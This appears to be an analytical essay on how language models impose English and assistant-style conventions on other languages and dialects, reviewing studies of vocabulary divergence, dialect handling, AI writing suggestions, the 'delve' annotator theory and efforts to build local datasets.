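Language teachers have argued about this since 1966, when the American linguist Robert Kaplan published a study of some 600 essays that foreign students had written in English. He argued that the students organized their paragraphs according to their own cultures' habits of thought. He drew English as a straight line, "Oriental" writing as a spiral around its subject, and writing by speakers of Romance languages as a line with detours. His practical point was that if the straight line is a convention rather than common sense, teachers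 have to explain it. The article founded the field of contrastive rhetoric.

Critics objected that Kaplan had stereotyped whole cultures. He put languages as unrelated as Chinese and Korean in one group, and he inferred how people write in their first language from essays in their second. A student's digressions might have come from inexperience or a poor grasp of English. His diagrams also made English look like the direct standard and other languages look like deviations from it.

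In the 2000s Ulla Connor proposed the name "intercultural rhetoric" for a more careful approach. Researchers compare texts of the same genre in both languages, such as sales letters. They also consider each writer's profession, education and purpose, and how writers adapt when they communicate with people from other cultures. For language models, this means comparing a model's Czech answer with what Czech writers produce in that genre, rather than with a theory of how Czechs think.

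### Answers in other languages

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, made such a comparison for vocabulary and grammar. They had six small tuned models write descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, then compared these with the entries that people had written in each language. For vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human word frequencies P and the model's word frequencies Q:

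JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q.

KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over words drawn from P. The divergence is 0% if the two sets of texts use every word equally often and 100% if they have no words in common. Two samples of human text also differ somewhat, so the first row gives a baseline:

| Vocabulary divergence from human text | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
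| Another human sample | 23.07% | 24.25% | 25.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (American developer) | 26.79% | 31.52% | 33.29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (French developer) | 23.30% | 28.73% | 39.02% |
| Qwen2 7B (Chinese developer) | 25.31% | 31.18% | 37.08% |

All three models chose words more naturally in English than in the other languages. Qwen2, which was developed in China, was further from human vocabulary in Chinese than Llama was, but Mistral, which was developed in France, came closest in French.

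Grammar followed a different pattern. Llama 3.1's sentence structures diverged more from human writing in English (16.80%) than in French (11.27%) or Chinese (10.32%). The researchers did find English-influenced patterns in the models' French and Chinese, but English influence does not explain all unnatural writing.

Milička and colleagues extended their study of register to Czech, using eight dimensions that linguists had derived from 137 features of Czech texts. No model came as close to human style in Czech as the best model did in English. Claude 3 Opus came closest, but its overall shift was nearly 40, only slightly below the worst scores in English.

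The two scores are not on quite the same scale. The Czech one combines eight dimensions instead of Biber's six, and both express shifts in standard errors, which get smaller as a corpus gets larger. Some models also responded badly to Czech instructions, so the researchers used English ones. But other results support the same conclusion. Some models missed the human style on all eight Czech dimensions, while none missed it on all six English ones. The Llama and davinci-002 base models could not produce usable Czech at all.

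Most models wrote Czech that was more cohesive, general and factual than the human writers' Czech. It also kept more to one topic and addressed the reader less. Some of these differences resemble those between the models' English and human English, so the models may be using one assistant register in both languages, though this doesn't show that the register came from English.

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages, three times each. French answers averaged 266 words and German ones 205, but these counts are hard to compare because German writes many compounds as one word. Lists appeared in 75.0% of the French answers, 72.2% of the English ones and 63.9% of the German ones. Baluta connects the low German figure with the conventions of German academic prose. But with only 36 answers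 per language, the gap between French and German is just four answers.

The same problem affects another of Baluta's findings. When a prompt contained an ambiguous reference, Claude declined to resolve it in all three German runs, but in Spanish it chose a meaning without saying so. Baluta attributes this to German norms of explicitness and Spanish directness. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a national habit, and her explanation risks the same fault that critics found in Kaplan.

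Baluta's stronger evidence is that she found "culturally neutralized templates" where she expected material specific to a culture. The exception was creative writing, in which the Romanian answers used nature imagery typical of Romanian literature. Baluta is an experienced language examiner who works in all six languages, but she was the only assessor, so another expert might disagree.

Prompting a model in another language also doesn't reliably produce the perspective of that language's culture. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested American and Chinese models with prompts in English and Chinese. Models mentioned more objects when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.71 on average, against 8.91), as a theory of East Asian perception predicts. But on a task about interpreting scenes, the results contradicted the theory, and a model's country of origin didn't reliably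 predict its responses either. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared interpersonal advice in 12 languages with advice in English. The effect of the prompting approach on tentativeness, emotion and tone varied substantially from model to model.

None of these studies compares the order of moves in human and machine answers to the same kinds of request, so the claim that chatbots impose English discourse structure on other languages, though plausible, is largely untested. The evidence is better for vocabulary and register.

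### When the user writes another English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted how often ten distinctive features of each variety appeared in the messages and the replies. One feature of Kenyan English was leaving out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay".

| Variety | Features in replies, as a share of those in messages |
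|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure is misleadingly high because eight of the nine British features that survived are also normal in American English. British spelling became much less common in the replies. Among the other varieties, those from countries with larger populations kept more of their features, perhaps because the training data contained more text from those countries.

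A reply doesn't have to copy the sender's dialect. A Scottish user may be happy with an answer in standard English. The ratings are more worrying, because native speakers judged replies to the eight less privileged varieties worse than replies to standard American and British English on stereotyping (19% worse), demeaning content (25%), comprehension (9%) and condescension (15%).

Imitating the user didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the sender's style, its replies showed less comprehension and more stereotyping. GPT-4's replies were warmer and showed more comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but they also contained more stereotyping (up 18%). The result shows that telling a model to sound Jamaican isn't enough to make it fair to Jamaican users, though both models are old and newer ones may do better.

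### Suggestions that change the writer

The default can also spread into people's own writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused.

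The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 would mean identical representations. The researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none, to see which group's style had shifted toward the other's. The suggestions brought Indians closer to Americans' unassisted style (an effect size of 0.22) than they brought Americans to Indians' (0.12). Both effects are small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts.

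The emails are the best test of form because their topic didn't require writers to mention Indian food or festivals. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country 82.9% of the time for emails written without suggestions, but only 60% of the time for emails written with them. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 emails in the second group, so always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The suggestions had removed almost everything the classifier could use. One of the phrases GPT-4o suggested most often was "finds you well", which is part of a stock opening.

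Correcting grammar doesn't explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, and for a food it was always pizza or sushi. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions, but what they wrote about their own topics became more generic. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common the change was.

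The suggestions also saved Indians an average of 99 seconds per task and Americans 71, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. But an Indian user who wants to finish an email probably cares more about the total time saved, and on that measure the Indians did at least as well.

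### The argument over "delve"

Some people think the influence also runs the other way, from Africa to the chatbots. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham complained online that a pitch he had received used the word "delve", a supposed sign of ChatGPT. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) recounts that many of those who objected were Nigerians, for whom the word is unremarkable. AI companies outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, and the journalist Alex Hern then suggested that the annotators may have taught the models their own formal English. Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory".

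This theory is right only if Nigerians use "delve" more than others do and annotators preferred answers with such words because of the English they speak. Juzek and Ward (2024) tested parts of the theory in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in medical abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. They checked collections of English from around the world and did not find these words to be especially common in any one variety.

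Those collections contain only about a million words per variety, which is a small sample for studying rare words. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian as in American text, but the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs. In Flaming Hydra's *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, a Nigerian writer guesses that Nigerians picked up the word from the American magazine.

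The results from Fleisig and colleagues also fit poorly with Hern's theory. GPT-3.5 dropped most Nigerian features from its replies and never added one that the user hadn't used. But the researchers counted features that distinguish the dialect, whereas the theory concerns formal vocabulary, so it could still be right.

In an experiment with 201 people in India, Juzek and Ward found no significant overall preference for abstracts that contained the overused words. Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

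Juzek and Ward (2025) later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and found that "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then showed pairs of abstracts to 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to imitate the workforce that rates chatbot answers. After excluding careless raters, they found that in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons, people preferred the version with more of the words the tuned model overuses.

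The preference is small and less certain than the paper suggests. It is significant in a simple test, but that test treats every rating as independent. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, but the test they report for it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Based on the regression's figures, the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance.

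Even a firm result would not settle the question about Africa, because the experiment had no American or British raters for comparison and the researchers had removed every abstract that contained "delve". Juzek and Ward offer other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already spreading before chatbots arrived. Rushed annotators, wherever they live, might also take impressive words as a sign of quality.

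Chooi used a change in the workforce as a natural experiment. Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi measured how far each model's word pairs were from Nigerian and American English, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

closeness to Nigerian English = distance from American English − distance from Nigerian English.

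The base models scored about the same, but tuning moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which many Nigerians consider too informal for writing.

This fits the theory, but Chooi infers that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 and cannot document it. Meta also changed much else between the two models. The Nigerian corpus is all written text, while the American one covers a broader range that includes speech. Llama 2 may simply have become more formal, which would bring it closer to any collection of careful prose. "Delve" was also more frequent in the tuned Llama 3.1, which probably had fewer Nigerian annotators or none, than in the tuned Llama 2, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With 12 and 7 word pairs, though, the counts are too small to be conclusive.

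In *im kenyan i dont write like chatgpt*, the Kenyan writer marcusolang recalls a client's request to rewrite a proposal "with a more human touch". The essay traces the style that bothered the client to the composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, use "wow words", build each paragraph around a topic sentence, and return to the proverb at the end. Teachers read top-scoring essays aloud as examples. Formal English had come to Kenya with the British Empire and remained the way into university and office jobs. The essay's explanation, which doesn't involve annotators, is that ChatGPT sounds Kenyan because it learned from the same kind of formal text.

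The exam essay follows a template, with required moves, model answers and graders who reward the form. Similar conventions could produce similar prose without any contact between Kenyan pupils and AI companies. However, this is one person's account. Formal pretraining text also can't be the whole explanation, because base models write less like assistants than tuned models do.

Resemblance alone does not show where a model's habit came from. The Kenyan essay lists "It is not only X, but also Y" among the patterns taught at school. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes a related figure, in which a writer corrects a phrase for emphasis, to web copywriting and motivational posts, and to later reinforcement by human raters. The author acknowledges that this is also an inference, since the study did not compare base and tuned models.

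### Building local standards

Some projects try to change the default by changing who writes the data. For Aya, a project led by Cohere's research arm, about 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or edited some 204,000 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. That averages about 3,100 pairs per language, comparable to a small instruction-tuning set. Recruiting fluent speakers of so many languages takes far more work than having a model translate an English dataset, but a translated dataset would keep the topics and structure of the English examples.

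The French Lucie project started earlier in training. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on equal amounts of French and English, about 33% each. Only 8% of Llama 3.1's training data was in languages other than English. The researchers worried that a model trained on little French would answer even cooking questions in a way suited to English speakers. They added books, newspapers and other documents from France's cultural heritage, and released two instruction-tuned versions, one of which used human data.

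Gouvert and colleagues call the results promising compared with leading models, but present the two versions as demonstrations rather than rivals to ChatGPT. They lacked the time and staff for preference training and limited their use of copyrighted and web text. So if Lucie scores below a commercial model, the scores can't show how much of the gap comes from its French conventions.

Benchmarks may also underrate models trained on locally written answers. In the SCAR experiments, a judge model rated a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers above one trained on human answers. Answers written by thousands of people from different countries will vary even more, and a judge that favors uniform assistant prose could mark down a model trained on them for the variety the dataset's makers wanted.

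Guo and colleagues, however, made models' Chinese more natural without a loss on general benchmarks. They used preference training in which the preferred answer was written by a person in Chinese and the rejected one was a version altered to sound unnatural. This corrected vocabulary and grammar, which are easier to change than the order of an argument or the choice of examples.

### One default or several

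A shared default has advantages. Someone who has learned where a chatbot puts its main point can find it in the next answer too. People who write in a second language can produce the standard form an employer expects, and do it faster, as the Indian participants did. Denying them that form to promote diversity would hurt the people it was meant to help, at least while employers still reward the standard form.

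But the benefits depend on how other people react. The Kenyan proposal met the formal standard, but the client thought a machine had written it. Chooi warns that AI-text detectors could make the same mistake about whole communities if models have learned their style. A shared default can also reinforce itself. Milička and colleagues expect weak support for smaller languages to reduce use, which leaves less text to train on and weakens support further.

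Having more than one default creates its own problems. Someone has to decide what counts as Nigerian or Czech style, and a rule written at head office may produce the kind of caricatures that native speakers noticed in GPT-3.5's imitations. Texts by local writers in the relevant genre are a safer guide, and local readers should judge the results. A user's dialect alone is also a poor reason to switch styles, because a Jamaican student may want a cover letter in standard English and a relaxed answer about dinner.

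Developers could avoid much of this conflict by standardizing fewer things. They could expect models in every language to put the answer where readers can find it and to understand users who write in a dialect, and let the choice of festival, the amount of small talk and the wording of a courtesy follow local practice. For example, ReAlign's email format includes a closing remark, and so do French business letters, but the French closing is a long formula of respect that would look absurd in a note to an American colleague.
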